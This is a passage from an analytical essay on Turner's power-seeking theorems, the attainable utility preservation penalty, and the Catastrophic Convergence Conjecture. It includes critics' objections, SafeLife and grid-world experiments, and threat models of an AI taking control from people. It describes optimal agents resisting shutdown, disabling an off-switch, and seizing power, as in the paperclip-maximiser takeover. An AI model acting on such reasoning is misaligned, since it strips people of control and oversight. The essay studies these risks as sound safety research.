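The vote also gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others to be specified in practice, and they later point out that designers usually try to write a good reward function. If the cell is a charging dock and the designers reward the robot for staying in it, the four permutations that favour the kitchen describe goals that nobody gave the robot. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to specify a member of the orbit that doesn't reward harmful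 power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers, and the theorem provides no evidence for it. The theorem replaces a choice of weights on goals with equal weights on permutations, and the equal weights also need a defence.

The result is stronger under the older assumption that rewards are independent and identically distributed. Permuting the states leaves such a distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member, and the inequality holds for that distribution rather than only for most of an orbit. The kitchen therefore has at least as much POWER as the cell, whatever distribution the rewards come from. For example, if each place has a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0, POWER is 0.1 in the cell and 0.19 in the kitchen. The order is the same with uniform rewards, where the values are much higher, at 1/2 and 2/3.

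These comparisons hold between pairs of states and don't necessarily combine into a ranking. The theorem shows that most distributions rank the cell below the poolside, where the agent can only make one-step dives, and that most rank the poolside below the kitchen. But these may not be the same distributions, so it doesn't follow that most distributions agree with the full order.

An action can also lead to more POWER without being optimal for more goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment with uniformly distributed rewards and a perfectly patient agent, where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of the goals. This can happen because POWER is an average of how well the agent can do across goals, and counting the goals for which an action is optimal ignores how much better that action is.

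### How many ways of being switched off

The permutations act on a list of states that someone has to choose. A perfectly patient agent's POWER depends on how many lasting outcomes it can choose among. With uniform rewards, the earlier formula *n*/(*n* + 1) gives a POWER of 2/3 to a machine left running with two such outcomes. If the model represents shutdown as a single state, a machine that has shut down has a POWER of 1/2.

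Now suppose the machine's arm can come to rest up, level or down, and the machine picks the position as it powers down. If the model treats these as three states, each with its own random reward, the machine's POWER as it powers down is 3/4. Shutting down then leads to more POWER than staying on, although only the description of the machine has changed.

The permutation argument doesn't prevent this reversal. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to three outcomes after shutdown and two outcomes of staying on. The highest reward falls on a shutdown outcome in 72 of them, so most assignments also favor shutdown. However, the reversal requires that the agent can choose where the arm comes to rest. If the arm came to rest at random, POWER would still be 1/2, however many positions the model distinguished.

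Turner and colleagues count the opposite way when they apply their results to the video game Pac-Man. They treat the screen that follows an immediate death as one terminal state, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. They conclude that most reward functions make it optimal for a patient player to avoid the ghosts. A sceptic could reply that they might just as well have split "game over" into an enormous number of states.

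Turner answers this objection in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, titled *MDPs are not subjective* on his website. He accepts that if reward functions could distinguish "5 googolplex" variants of being caught by the red ghost, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) But he says that they can't, and that we can check this. The agent's architecture determines how it encodes states and actions. We may not know those encodings, but we can't imagine whatever ones we like, and once they are fixed, the tendencies of optimal policies are not subjective.

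This works well for Pac-Man but less well for the arm, since an ordinary camera can tell three positions apart. On Turner's account, two machines with the same motors in the same factory could differ in POWER because only one of them has a camera pointed at its arm. A particular machine's POWER therefore depends on what it can detect as well as on what it can do.

### A log of every action

A critic in the forum discussions of the theorems took the problem further by adding a log of everything the agent has done to the description of the world. The agent can do the same things as before, but it never returns to an earlier state, because the log keeps growing. Suppose every room has two buttons. In the kitchen, one keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the bedroom, while in the cell neither does anything. With the log, each press leads to a new state even in the cell. If every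 state has its own independent random reward, the cell and the kitchen have identical branching trees of rewards, so their POWER is the same at every discount rate. For an agent that cares only about the next step, it is 2/3 in both.

Turner agreed that POWER would be constant in such a model and saw no problem with that, because the model contains no strategy that helps with a wide range of goals. He added that the representation of states and actions determines which reward functions anyone can express, and that the theory should reflect this.

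The critic found that hard to accept for realistic worlds. One of his examples was a chatbot dealing with a customer in a world as complicated as the Earth. A sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer or hack their computer, which is the kind of behaviour people worry about when they worry about power-seeking. Turner replied that a complicated environment full of other actors doesn't guarantee such an incentive, and that whether there is one depends on the environment's structure. The critic also pointed out that the log could be a tiny part of the world, such as a security camera's recording of a robot. Turner found the example interesting but said the log's size was irrelevant.

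Both sides can be right about the mathematics, because the log affects POWER only through goals whose rewards depend on it. If no goal in the distribution has rewards that depend on the log, the optimal values are the same as without it, and with uniform rewards for the rooms, POWER in the cell goes back to 1/2. Likewise, if the three positions of the arm always share one reward, the machine's POWER as it powers down goes back to 1/2. The trouble comes from drawing a separate reward for every state in the finer description, rather than from the description itself. Drawing rewards this way gives a lot of weight to goals such as pressing the left-hand button on exactly the second, fifth and ninth occasions.

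One reply was that people rarely specify goals of that kind. A reward function simple enough to write down usually rewards having more of something and leaves the agent some way to get more of it. A reviewer of Turner's work suggested looking instead at how the parts of the world affect one another. In a strategy game, players constantly create and destroy units and buildings, so little lasts except a few counts of resources, and anyone who wants to influence the distant future has to compete for those resources. Turner agreed that a theory along these lines could be an important step. It would explain why many goals favour the same things without treating every pattern of rewards as equally likely. It would still have to leave out, or give little weight to, goals that concern only what is close at hand.

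### Do goals rise and fall together?

The choice of weights would matter less if the attainable utilities of most goals rose and fell together, as they do between positions A and C. Experiments with AUP, which penalizes changes in an agent's own abilities, gave some early evidence that they often do.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, including the one with the crate. In the other four, the agent could bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a vase it had rescued back on a conveyor belt that would destroy it, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. By default the agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. It learned the Q-values over 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, acting entirely at random in the first 4,000. The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time and compared the results with those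 of relative reachability and of an agent with no penalty.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with a model of the world | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
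| AUP compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures in the table come from the choice of baseline, from ignoring gains and from looking only one step ahead. None clearly comes from the choice of auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability, whose only goals are to reach particular states, would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains, so two very different sets of goals seemed to offer much the same protection.

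They took the success of so few random goals as a sign that optimal values are correlated across goals. One reason for such a correlation in these worlds is that reaching the target ends the episode, which reduces the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty then equals the total the formula divides it by, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ whatever the auxiliary goals are. With λ above 1, the agent never finishes by reaching the target.

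Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved the method to SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The SafeLife agent moves around a large grid, sees a 25 by 25 window of cells, and can create or destroy living cells next to it. Green cells don't affect its task reward. The side-effect score measures how much the final green patterns differ from what they would have been without the agent. The true goal is assumed to include leaving those patterns alone.

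This experiment used only one auxiliary goal. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, learned to reduce what the agent saw to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of that reward the agent could obtain from different situations. In most runs, the agent then trained on its task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps. The baseline was the same training algorithm, PPO, without a penalty. The results for each task are generally averages over four sets of eight random environments, with five runs on each set.

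| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, with few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Building patterns, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | similar |

Preserving the ability to achieve one arbitrary goal therefore reduced the damage on all four tasks, but by very different amounts. The reduction also varied within a task, and in a separate sweep of settings on the first task, the default settings produced just over half the side effects of PPO. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state protected the green cells better on the second and fourth tasks, but the agent trained with it usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random.

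"Random" also needs qualifying here, because the auxiliary goal came from an autoencoder, a network that had learned to summarise what the agent saw. Turner and colleagues avoided uniformly random rewards because the agent would need an extreme amount of experience to learn to pursue them. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, which adds up parts of the picture with random weights, the penalty removed 48% of the side effects on the third task but almost none on the fourth. The choice of auxiliary goal clearly made a difference. In the grid worlds, adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task, and the researchers were surprised that this did not happen in SafeLife when they tried four and eight.

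They suggested that destroying patterns lowers optimal value for a wide range of goals, and that optimal value in a state is heavily correlated across reward functions. Neither experiment measured that correlation directly, and both looked mainly at damage, which tends to be bad for many goals at once. A choice between A and B is different because what helps with fishing makes wheat and stone harder to obtain. The experiments give little guidance on how common such conflicts are.

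### From auxiliary goals to scores

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to the supervision of agents built on language models. They repeat the idea that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true one. But in place of each Q-value they allow any function that scores actions, such as a rule of thumb or a smaller language model's rating, so their method no longer needs auxiliary goals in the original sense. As in AUP, the penalty is a sum of absolute differences, here between each function's score for an action and its score for a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The agent picks the action that maximizes its own score minus λ times the penalty.

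The scorers don't have to agree about what is good or be drawn from a distribution of goals. For their guarantee, Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline is harmless and that, for every other available action, at least one scorer scores it differently from the baseline. If there are finitely many states and actions, a large enough λ then makes the agent always choose the baseline. The method raises λ after harmful actions and lowers it after harmless ones, which keeps long-run average harm at or below a target.

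The choice of scorers still matters because it affects the size of the differences. If the agent's own score for an action exceeds its score for the baseline by at most *B*, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, then a λ of *B*/κ is enough to rule out harm. With *B* at 0.5, that λ is 5 when κ is 0.1 and 50 when κ is 0.01. If harmful actions barely change the scores, the agent therefore needs a large λ, which makes it far more cautious about other actions that change them more.

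A scorer that uses bigger numbers contributes more to the sum, so the scale of the scores also acts as a weight, as it did for the three goals at A and B. But the guarantee doesn't require the scores to correlate with the true goal, because somebody observes how much harm each action did and the method adjusts λ accordingly. AUP had no such feedback, so it had to rely on the same events affecting both its auxiliary goals and the true one.

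## Catastrophe as the loss of ability to get what one wants

*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) defines a catastrophe for you as something that destroys your ability to get what you want. An *objective catastrophe* is something that does this to a lot of agents, such as an asteroid hitting the Earth. Under both definitions, death, pain and physical damage count only insofar as they stop agents from getting what they want.

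### Pebbles and asteroids

Turner had introduced this sense of "objective" earlier in his series, with a story about a robot from a planet whose inhabitants morally value collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which the inhabitants know to be worthless, and the robot feels that the universe is now empty. A human might worry about relations with the robots but would not mourn the pebbles. Turner then imagines people being tortured on a distant planet. Humans want to help them, but the robot doesn't care because no pebbles are at stake. Turner says both events have *value impact*, meaning that they matter to agents with particular goals.

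An asteroid that hits the planet an agent is standing on has *objective impact*, because it matters to the agent whatever its goals are. It would stop a robot from hoarding pebbles and a human from helping people, because both would be dead.

Objective impact still depends on where an agent is. The destruction of the Earth would not matter to a robot safe on its home planet, but it would matter very much to a human visiting that planet. Finding $100 helps the finder with most goals but does nothing for the rest of the universe. When a reader pointed out that cash would be useless in an economy that ran on pebbles, Turner agreed that a resource's importance depends heavily on context.

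The same event can have both kinds of impact. A promotion brings money, which is useful for many things, and a job that the person may want for its own sake. A catastrophe is an extreme impact that leaves the agent unable to get what it wants. In the comments on TurnTrout's essay, Rafael Harth described objective catastrophes as those that hurt agents with very different goals, because they make it harder to achieve things like staying alive, which help with many other goals.

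Turner illustrates the asteroid with three kinds of agent and four goals:

| Goal | AI | Humans | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving | high, then low | high, then low | high, then low |
| Promoting what humans value | high, then low | high, then low | low throughout |
| Building red cubes | high, then low | high, then low | low throughout |
| Looking at blue things | high, then low | high, then low | high, then low |

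Ten of the twelve abilities collapse, and the trout never had the other two. The third row is useful because hardly anyone wants to build red cubes, so it separates losing an ability from losing something that people happen to care about.

### The first shoe

Under the first definition, anything could be a catastrophe for some agent. TurnTrout imagines one that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 at every step until someone ties a shoe, and nothing afterwards. With γ at 0.9, its attainable utility is 10 if it can prevent shoe-tying forever. Once someone ties a shoe, its attainable utility falls permanently to 0. The agent suffers a value-specific catastrophe but keeps its other abilities, such as surviving, building red cubes and looking at blue things.

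TurnTrout finds such goals rather silly. He says in a footnote that in most finite Markov decision processes, most reward functions have several ways of accumulating reward, so a single event is unlikely to ruin them. This claim is about how many reward functions of each kind there are, so it is weak evidence about which goals real agents have. He also thinks that most human catastrophes are objective, because people who keep their power can usually make something they value.

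### A trauma that affects only humans

A possible counterexample is a psychologically traumatising event that leaves humans unable to get what they want but does nothing to trout or AIs. Since only humans suffer, human values might seem as delicate as the shoe agent's. TurnTrout replies that the human mind, not human values, is delicate here. Traumatised people are also worse at building red cubes, reliably looking at blue things and surviving. Their power has fallen, whereas the shoe agent keeps its power over everything except shoes.

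One can test whether a loss comes from an agent's values or from its power by asking how well the agent could now pursue goals it doesn't have.

The test doesn't work well with optimal value, however, because a traumatised person's body can still make the movements that would build a red cube. If the environment includes only the body and its surroundings, the person's attainable utility hardly changes. The trauma lowers it only if the model also limits which plans the person can find or carry out, as Turner and colleagues' revised measure of power does. So Turner's reading of this case relies on the everyday notion of ability, and his theorems about optimal policies don't directly support it.

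### An empty fish tank

An ability can be destroyed even if the agents who would have it don't exist. TurnTrout explains in another footnote that breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live there even if the tank is empty. On this view, an asteroid that made the Earth uninhabitable would be an objective catastrophe even if hardly anyone was there when it struck.

If absent agents count, there must be some limit on which ones. Turner's unreachable stars are a hard case, because an agent living among them would lose its home if they were rearranged, just as the imaginary fish would. He describes objective impact on a place as impact on agents whose plans involve it. This excludes the stars, but no fish has plans for the tank either. Perhaps the difference is that somebody could still buy a fish. In that case, the limit would be absent agents who might realistically turn up, and someone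 has to judge which ones those are.

### Many goals or many agents

Turner's definition combines two senses of "objective". A loss can be objective because an agent in a certain position would suffer it whatever its goal, or because many agents suffer it, each with respect to its own goal.

Write *A*ᵢ(*g*) for how well agent *i* could achieve goal *g*, and *g*ᵢ for the goal that agent *i* actually has. Loss across goals means that *A*ᵢ(*g*) falls for nearly every *g*, with the agent held fixed. Loss across agents means that *A*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ) falls for many different *i*. The distinction between value impact and objective impact uses the first sense, and the wording of "objective catastrophe" uses the second. Turner's cases, including a takeover by an AI that maximises paperclips, come out as follows:

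| Event | For which goals does ability fall? | Which agents lose what they want? |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid hits the Earth | nearly all | nearly all agents on Earth |
| Pebbles turn to obsidian | hoarding pebbles | all who value pebbles |
| Someone ties the first shoe | keeping shoes untied | the shoe agent |
| A trauma disables humans | nearly all, for humans | humans only |
| A paperclip maximiser takes over | nearly all, for humans | humans and trout, while the AI gains |

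The second row is a problem for the definition. If the planet has billions of inhabitants, losing the pebbles destroys many agents' ability to get what they want, so the definition, taken literally, makes the loss an objective catastrophe. But Turner uses it as his leading example of value impact, so he must mean agents with many different goals, not just many agents who all want the same thing.

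The two senses are easy to confuse because the fish tank example connects them. If a position becomes worse for nearly every goal, nearly any agent that might occupy it would lose. So if we count agents that aren't there, a loss across many goals is also a loss across many possible agents. Confusing the two senses causes no trouble in the asteroid example, because every position on Earth gets worse.

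A takeover makes some positions worse and others better. Turner's small-scale example is a settlement that someone seizes from its owner, fortifies and fills with hired guards. The soil is as good as before, but only the new occupier can farm it. For nearly any goal that needs the land, the former owner is now in a worse position and the occupier in a better one. Likewise, if a paperclip maximiser took over the world, humans would become less able to survive, build red cubes or do most other things, and the AI would become more able to do them.

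The AI might become better able to promote what humans value. It would have more energy, materials and machines than people ever had, and could use them for human purposes if it had a reason to. A measure that counted anyone's ability to promote human values, including the AI's, would therefore show a gain while humans were losing the ability to get what they want. The definition of catastrophe avoids this problem only if it specifies whose ability counts.

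An average across agents can hide a human loss of power. Suppose humans and an AI each start with a score of 10 for their ability to achieve some range of goals. An asteroid that lowers both scores to 2 changes the average by −8. If a takeover instead lowers the human score to 2 and raises the AI's to 18, the average doesn't change, even though the human loss is identical. Two agents can't both control the same resources, so a measure that lets one agent's gain cancel another's loss is a poor guide to takeovers.

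### Dethroning people without an objective catastrophe

Charlie Steiner raised a related worry in the comments on TurnTrout's essay. Most objective catastrophes are also catastrophes for humans, but an agent that pursued its goal while avoiding objective catastrophes would apparently still have an incentive to remove humans from power. It would do roughly as much harm to people as it could without causing an objective catastrophe.

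The objection is strong if "objective" means loss across agents. A rule might forbid an AI from ruining the prospects of more than 1% of the agents in a region with a thousand people and a million fish. An AI that took everything from the people and left the fish alone would comply, because it would affect only about 0.1% of the agents. Counting only humans would prevent this, but the rule would then have to specify what counts as a human and what humans must remain able to do. Turner had hoped to avoid writing such details into an AI's objective.

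Steiner called the problem "stability under optimization". A distinction that works well when people use it to describe events can fail when a machine searches for the best plan that stays just on the permitted side of it. Asteroids harm humans and other agents alike, but they don't search for plans, so they are no evidence that an optimising agent would also harm both.

TurnTrout replied that he wasn't proposing to optimise directly for "not an objective catastrophe", which he called "just a useful concept". The penalty in his proposal, AUP, depends on the AI's abilities, so it doesn't need a list of the agents who might lose theirs. If the AI has to gain power to dethrone people, the penalty discourages the takeover even though the fish are unharmed.

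The reply is adequate for the conjecture, which doesn't need the notion of an objective catastrophe. In explaining the conjecture, Turner treats humanity as having avoided a catastrophe exactly when its long-term attainable utility is still reasonably high. This is the first definition, with humanity as the "you". A takeover that spared every trout would be a catastrophe in that sense. The notion of objective catastrophe is meant to explain why such an event would be so bad for people without first describing what people want.

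### Worse than an asteroid

Andrew Jacob Sauer objected that the definition doesn't distinguish between catastrophes of different severity. An asteroid strike is terrible for most agents, but not by every standard humans care about, since it would, for instance, end torture. An AI whose goal was to harm people could cause something much worse.

Optimal value can express the difference between death and torture. Suppose a person's goal gives a reward of 1 for each step of a decent life, 0 for each step after death and −1 for each step of torture. With γ at 0.9, the person's attainable utility is 10 if a decent life is available indefinitely, 0 after a fatal asteroid strike and −10 if an AI can torture the person forever. The word "destroys" covers both losses, although the loss from torture is twice as large as the loss from death.

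Power averaged over many unrelated goals can fail to show whether death or torture is worse. Neither a dead person nor a tortured prisoner can build red cubes, catch fish or grow wheat, so the two have nearly the same power if the average gives little weight to avoiding torture. Loss of power therefore helps explain why both events are disasters for people, but only a goal that counts torture as worse than death can distinguish them in this way.

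Sauer's example also shows that even the asteroid doesn't damage every goal. For an agent that cares only about ending torture on Earth, the strike is a complete success. The agent doesn't have to survive to get what it wants, because its reward depends only on the state of the world.

Turner accepted that some catastrophes are worse than others. He said that we can call a class of outcomes good without claiming that each is as good as possible, and that "catastrophe" can work the same way. Sauer had given a case in which this difference in severity affects a decision. Suppose somebody is very likely to release an AI that wants to harm people, and you have a paperclip maximiser in a box. Releasing the paperclip maximiser might be the best option, even though it would raise the chance of a catastrophe from high to practically certain. Turner agreed. We therefore shouldn't minimise the probability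 of catastrophe, as he defines it, without considering how bad the catastrophes would be.

Sauer also suspected that the definition was really about humans losing control, which he thought would happen even if a friendly AI took over. TurnTrout answered that a powerful agent that helps you get what you want does not destroy your ability to get it, so its arrival is not a catastrophe.

This answer makes a person's ability depend partly on what the AI is willing to do. Suppose an AI controls everything and reliably helps people achieve their present goals, but wouldn't help with any others. In the notation above, *A*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ) is high for each person, while *A*ᵢ(*g*) is low for nearly every other goal. By the first definition there has been no catastrophe, yet people have lost a great deal of power. If they later wanted something else, they couldn't get it. We could detect this loss with the earlier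 test of considering goals that an agent doesn't have.

### How much, for how many and for how long

TurnTrout doesn't say how large a loss has to be to count as a catastrophe. "Destroys" suggests that almost nothing is left, but that is hard to put a number on. On the formal measure of power with uniform random rewards, an agent shut in a cell with no choices still scores 1/2, so its imprisonment would never count as a catastrophe if the threshold were near zero. One could set the threshold relative to what the agent had before, but then a further small loss could count as a catastrophe for an agent that was already nearly helpless.

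Turner also doesn't say how many agents must lose the ability to get what they want. A reader of the earlier essay wasn't sure that value impact and objective impact could be robustly distinguished, and noted that Turner had given no general way to do it. Turner took the question to be where to draw the line if an impact mattered to half of all agents, a tenth, or one in ten thousand. He replied that natural events seem to affect either a very low or a very high percentage of agents, so the answer should usually be obvious without an exact line. His exception was a contrived event that shuts off every agent whose goal, when written in code, begins with a zero.

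Other readers' examples fit this less well. One reader described getting into a doctoral programme at Berkeley. The stipend would have been useful to almost anybody, but admission mattered mainly because it offered a chance to learn about AI alignment and live near friends. The reader compared it to a non-transferable $100 gift voucher for one chain of shops, which is useful for quite a lot of goals but not for many others. Turner's own example of a flooded forest, where deer are worse off and fish are better off, is also hard to place at either extreme.

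Treating humanity as a single agent also overlooks cases where one person's ability rises while everyone else's falls. If an AI obeyed one owner and left everyone else helpless, humanity would still have power in the sense that some human could achieve a great deal. Whether this is a catastrophe for "us" depends on how we combine different people's abilities, and Turner gives no rule for doing so.

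A similar choice arises when he describes a takeover as "overfitting" the landscape of attainable utilities to one agent's goal, making the world very good for that goal at the expense of the rest. He acknowledges in a footnote that this idea implicitly involves a prior distribution over other agents' goals, but this doesn't trouble him because he intends the idea only as a conceptual tool: "Basically, you know it when you see it." That is reasonable for an asteroid, but a rule would be useful in cases where people disagree.

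The discount rate, γ, partly determines how long a loss has to last to count as catastrophic. Suppose an agent normally earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a disaster stops it from earning anything for the next ten steps before everything returns to normal. The agent keeps a γ^10 share of its attainable utility, which is about 35% if γ is 0.9 and about 90% if γ is 0.99.

Turner's reference to humanity's *long-term* attainable utility suggests a γ close to 1. Permanent losses would then matter most, which suits a concern with extinction or irreversible takeover, but long temporary losses would look small. If each step is a year and γ is 0.9999, a century in which people could achieve nothing would reduce their attainable utility by only about 1%.

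## The argument from misaligned goals to catastrophe

Turner says that the conjecture follows from two claims. The first is that while people still control the future, their long-term attainable utility is reasonably high, so they have not suffered a catastrophe. The second is that, realistically, agents' only reason to take control from people is to gain power for their own goals. He includes "realistically" to allow for malicious agents, which value harm to people for its own sake. He is "fairly sure" of the second claim. He considers only a single smart AI and leaves aside what might happen when many people deploy similar ones.

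A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it stays optimal as the agent comes to care more about the future. Turner calls a reward function aligned if all its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want, so a single bad one makes it misaligned. By this definition, a reward function that gives every state the same reward is misaligned, because every policy is optimal for it, including catastrophic ones that kill everybody. Yet it gives the agent no reason to seek power. The simplest repair is to consider only goals that favour some outcomes over others.

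Now suppose an AI has a misaligned goal that isn't malicious, and the best way of pursuing it ends in catastrophe. The argument that power-seeking is the reason has four premises and two conclusions:

1. A catastrophe for humanity leaves people's long-term attainable utility low.
2. While people control the future, their long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high.
3. So in this catastrophe, people lose control of the future.
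4. An optimal policy takes control from people only if the agent's goal gives it a reason to.
5. A goal that isn't malicious gives an agent a reason to take control from people only as a way of gaining power for that goal.
6. So the policy is catastrophic because of power-seeking.

Turner doesn't state premise 4, but the argument needs it because an AI could ruin people without having any reason to. Suppose the most productive way of making paperclips releases a poisonous gas, and filters would slightly reduce output. The AI has no reason to spare people, even if it has no reason to take control from them. Turner mentions an AI that starts a nuclear war by mismanaging the power grid, and he allows that such catastrophes have causes other than power-seeking. He claims that power-seeking tends to be what makes catastrophic policies optimal. In the gas example, however, releasing the gas is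 optimal because filters would reduce output. Turner could reply that people would try to stop an AI from poisoning them, which would give it a reason to take control first. That reply works only if people notice the danger in time.

### Dying on the moon

The argument concerns only goals whose optimal policies are catastrophic, and it doesn't show how many such goals there are. Turner's wording, "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies", suggests that most misaligned goals have such policies.

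Joe Collman, a commenter on Turner's essay, compared this wording with "People teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen." That sentence is true, but people with oxygen would still die there from the lack of air pressure. Collman suggested that Turner instead say what he seemed to mean, which is that if a goal isn't evil but its optimal policy is catastrophic, the reason is power-seeking. This is the weak reading. The strong reading is that most misaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, and that the reason is power-seeking. Collman worried that readers would accept the weak reading and then draw conclusions that need the strong one.

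Neither reading implies the other. Imagine 1,000 misaligned goals, none of them malicious, in two different worlds:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic because of power-seeking | 10 | 900 |
| Catastrophic for another reason | 0 | 50 |
| Not catastrophic | 990 | 50 |
| Weak reading | true | false |
| Strong reading | false | true |

Turner explains "tend to have" as meaning that, realistically, power-seeking is the reason to worry about catastrophe, which supports the weak reading. But he also believed something close to the strong reading. At the end of the series, he gave a 75% probability to the claim that agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning algorithms on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, he described an AI that grades all the outcomes it could bring about and picks the best. He thought that only a very small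 set of objectives would lead such an AI to a non-catastrophic outcome, and that finding one would probably be hard.

The strong reading needs three more premises:

7. Most misaligned goals reward gaining power.
8. An agent that gains a lot of power takes some of it from people.
9. The goals that reward gaining power reward gaining so much that people's attainable utility ends up low.

Each premise has to hold for a large share of goals, because the exceptions accumulate. If four-fifths of misaligned goals reward gaining power, four-fifths of those lead to taking power from people, and four-fifths of those lead to taking enough for a catastrophe, then only 51% of misaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies. Turner supports premise 8 by arguing that agents compete for the same resources.

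### What follows from the definitions

If power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, then taking control from people reduces their power almost by definition, because someone who can no longer influence the future can achieve few goals that depend on it. This step of the argument therefore needs little evidence, but it also proves less than it may seem to.

People can lose power without a catastrophe, as in the earlier case of an AI that controls everything but reliably serves their present goals. The step from lost power to catastrophe also requires the new controller to withhold what people want. That is likely if its goal is misaligned, but it isn't true by definition. Premise 2 isn't true by definition either, because people could in principle keep control and use it badly. Turner's defence of that premise relies on claims about what people value.

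It may also seem true by definition that agents have a reason to seek power. In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow complains that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, then it is obviously useful and saying so is uninteresting. This complaint only partly applies to Turner's formal measure, POWER, because an action can lead to more POWER without being optimal for most goals. Whether gaining POWER serves an agent's goals is therefore a real question. The definitions don't settle it, and they don't show how much power an agent would have reason to take or from whom.

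### Removing the reason to seek power

The conceptual version of AUP relies on the conjecture. It penalises an agent for changing its power, in the everyday sense of the word. Turner imagines such an agent making paperclips. It wouldn't build lots of factories or copy itself, because both would make it much more powerful, but it might make the production line a little more efficient.

The argument that this agent is safe uses the contrapositive of the weak reading. If every catastrophic optimal policy is catastrophic because of power-seeking, then a goal that gives no reason to seek power has no catastrophic optimal policy. The designers don't need to know what people value, or how many misaligned goals are dangerous. In World A, the penalty would prevent every catastrophe, although few goals would lead to one without it. In World B, where the strong reading is true, it would prevent 900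 catastrophes but might not prevent the other 50.

Collman's analogy also points to a difficulty with the contrapositive. Suppose that everyone ever teleported to the moon died from lack of oxygen. This wouldn't show that a traveller with an oxygen tank would live, because nobody had taken one. An agent with the AUP penalty is like the traveller with the tank. Its goal is the task reward minus the penalty, so the weak reading must also be true of such goals, not just of simpler ones like making paperclips. An optimal policy for the new goal will exploit any way of earning task reward that harms people without changing the agent's power.

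In practice, the penalty would reduce the incentive to gain power but might not remove it, so its size matters. Turner proposes starting with a large penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful. He says this avoids catastrophe if catastrophes require, for example, ten times as much power as reasonable policies do.

Whether a penalty on gaining power works also depends on the rewards. Suppose a reasonable plan earns a reward of 1 and adds 1 unit of power, while a takeover earns 5 and adds 10 units. If the penalty is λ per unit, the plans' net rewards are 1 − λ and 5 − 10λ. With λ above 1, the agent does nothing. When λ drops just below 1, it chooses the reasonable plan, and it prefers the takeover only when λ falls below about 0.44. But if the takeover earned 20, it would become worthwhile as soon as λ fell below 2, while the reasonable plan was still a net loss. With a tenfold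 difference in power, the penalty can work only if the reasonable plan earns more than a tenth of what the takeover would.

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the POWER paper, summarised the argument for the conjecture as intuitive "but certainly not ironclad", though it was his favourite part of the series. He thinks researchers should aim mainly to prevent an AI from causing a catastrophe "intentionally", without trying to guarantee that it makes no accidental mistakes. He saw the conjecture as one way to make that aim precise, and as a crisper version of the idea that AI accident risk comes from subgoals that help with many different goals, such as acquiring resources. The badly managed power grid isn't a problem for Shah's aim, which doesn't cover accidents. The poisonous gas is harder to classify, because the AI releases it knowingly but has no interest in the deaths.

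### Can one separate power from the goal?

The weak reading requires distinguishing catastrophes that a goal rewards directly from those it rewards because they give the agent power. Krakovna doubted this distinction.

Some goals seem to belong on both sides. Suppose an AI's goal is to keep a steel bridge from rusting, and the most reliable way is to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. The AI wouldn't care whether people could live without oxygen, so its goal isn't malicious. But it would have to build an enormous amount of machinery and overcome everyone who objected, so it would have a strong reason to seek power. A penalty for gaining power might therefore stop it.

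Now suppose somebody has already given the AI the machinery. It could remove the oxygen without gaining more power, and its goal would still reward doing so. If the goal isn't malicious, this is a counterexample to the weak reading. One could call a goal malicious whenever pursuing it directly kills people, but then the weak reading would hold only because "malicious" had been defined to cover every exception. The case also suggests that AUP protects people best from agents that still have to gain the power they need.

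### What the theorem proves

Turner and his co-authors' main theorem supports premise 7, that most misaligned goals reward gaining power. It concerns a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward. Such an agent can ignore any reward it collects on the way and consider only how it will spend its time in the end. It could stay in the kitchen forever, or keep diving into the pool and coming up again. Turner and colleagues describe each of these long-run behaviors by the share of time the agent spends in each state, and call this set of shares a *recurrent state distribution*.

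The theorem compares two groups of endings that the agent can reach, a larger and a smaller, under two conditions:

- Swapping states in pairs turns the smaller group into part or all of the larger one.
- The states that appear in these two groups don't appear in any other ending that is the single best one for some goal.

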